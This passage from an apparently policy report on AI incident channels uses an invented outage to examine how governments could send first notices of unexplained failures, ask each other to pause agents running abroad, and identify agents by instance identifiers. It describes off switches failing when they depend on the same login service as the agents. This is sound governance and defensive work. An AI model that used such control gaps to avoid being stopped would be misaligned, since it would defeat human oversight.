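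Astria may claim that there was a theft and that the connection came from a server in Belmar, but not that Belmar's government ordered the theft. It also may not claim that the thief caused the outage, because the thief could have taken advantage of a failure that had already started. Belmar should not use the first notice as proof of its innocence. The agreement would have to state that a first notice reports what the sender knows and does not clear anyone.

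Accidents and attacks sometimes coincide. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system in the same month as the outages at Microsoft, the aviation authority and the banks. The government attributed those outages to technical faults, and nobody has publicly linked the breach to them. Attacks also cause some outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes the drone strikes that knocked out Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March.

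Rubio said every indicator pointed to a cause of the November outages that had "nothing to do with" a hostile actor or another country, according to Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026). The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a congressional hearing that the outages were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack "based on what we know today". Clayton's wording suits an incident notice better because he could have reported new evidence the next morning without contradicting himself.

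Frequent corrections could make every notice look unreliable. The sender can reduce this risk by separating what it has established from what it only suspects, because most corrections will then apply to the suspicions.

### Stopping agents in another country

In all three versions, the fastest remedy is to stop some of the agents, many of which run abroad. If every check between companies stopped, the backlog would shrink by 200,000 logins a minute, so even six million waiting logins would clear in half an hour. Purchasing agents could keep repeating their own requests in the meantime. Astria's government can ask companies at home to stop the checks, but it has no authority over a port agent in Belmar. It can block Belmar's traffic, but this also shuts out people and makes Astria look hostile.

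The channel therefore needs a standard request to pause agents. The request would name the overloaded service, describe the traffic and propose a short pause, perhaps an hour, which the two sides could renew. The other government would reply within 30 minutes, saying whether it had arranged a full pause, a partial one or none. A government must remain free to refuse, because it may know that the agents are doing vital work, such as ordering blood for a hospital. It should not have to explain a refusal in detail, because a rival could then use pause requests to find out what the agents do.

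Belmar might also suspect that Astria wants to stop Belmar's agents for commercial or military reasons. Limiting requests to traffic that reaches one named service would reduce that suspicion. So would an assurance that the sender has made the same request to its own companies. The login service could confirm this from its records.

The company that runs an agent usually understands best what will happen if it stops. A Eurasia Review article argues that a customer should be able to stop an agent from spending money while letting it continue to read records and prepare drafts. This would answer many requests better than a complete shutdown.

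The same article points out that if an agent, its off switch and the backup system all depend on the same login service, none of them may work when that service fails. In the invented outage, staff at some companies cannot log in to stop the agents that are locking them out. They have to telephone their cloud provider and prove who they are, which is why the pauses take until hour 18. A country that promises to answer stop requests should require companies to keep and test a control that works without the shared service.

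### Knowing who runs which agent

A stop request works only if somebody can find the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that internet addresses may not reliably identify a particular agent, and one address can serve many agents.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer (the company that put the agent into service). An "agent card" could hold further information.

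*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session, because an investigator may otherwise not know whom to investigate after an incident. In the invented outage, thousands of agents may use the same model, so an order to stop the model would also cut off customers who have nothing to do with the ports. With instance identifiers, the order could be limited to certain instances.

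*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could support action against the particular agents causing harm, much as an operating system uses process numbers to restrict one program without shutting down the computer. It also considers existing substitutes, including OAuth tokens, which let software act on a user's behalf. A login service that issues these tokens already has part of the record it needs. A failed login produces no token, but the request may still identify the software that sent it.

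Identifiers would have shortened the wait until hour 9. The login service could have counted requests by operator as soon as it suspected automated traffic, and each government could have received a list of companies to call. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that a service with human customers may have more difficulty requiring identifiers than one that deals only with agents, and a login service for banks has millions of human customers. The paper also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. An incident notice would usually need only a count for each operator, without any users' names.

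Even perfect identifiers would only show who runs the agents. To see why the load kept growing, investigators would also need a shared reference, such as an order number, that connects a purchasing agent's login with the port agent's check. Companies already put order numbers on invoices, and agents could attach a scrambled version to their login requests. This would let the login service match two requests without revealing what anyone had bought.

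### What the present agreements provide

Handling the hypothetical outage would require five things that ordinary incident rules do not provide, because those rules are written for known incidents with an owner. The table compares these five requirements with what the United States and China have published.

| Need | What the two governments have publicly agreed |
|---|---|
| Notice before the cause is known | Nothing forbids it, and nothing requires it |
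| A sender when nobody owns the failure | No rule |
| Joint messages | No rule |
| Requests to stop agents abroad | No rule |
| Agent identifiers | No rule |

The channel would help with the first need once it exists. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two September sentences, which refer to AI or SI "incidents" without mentioning a cause, so either government could use the channel for an unexplained failure. Bessent's narrower description in November covers each country's own models and would leave out a failure that had not been attributed to either country's models. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but a duty officer could not work out what to send from a general pledge.

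Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. With two sentences in the operating rules, the two governments could allow notices of incidents whose cause is unknown and name who sends the notice when a failure has no owner. Joint messages need a few approved phrases and a rehearsal. Stop requests are harder because they depend on domestic powers and on companies being reachable at night. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably some dedicated technical staff. Those staff could also handle stop requests. Identifiers will probably take longest, since companies in many countries would have to adopt them. Until then, a government that receives a stop request will have to find the agents by asking its cloud providers one at a time.
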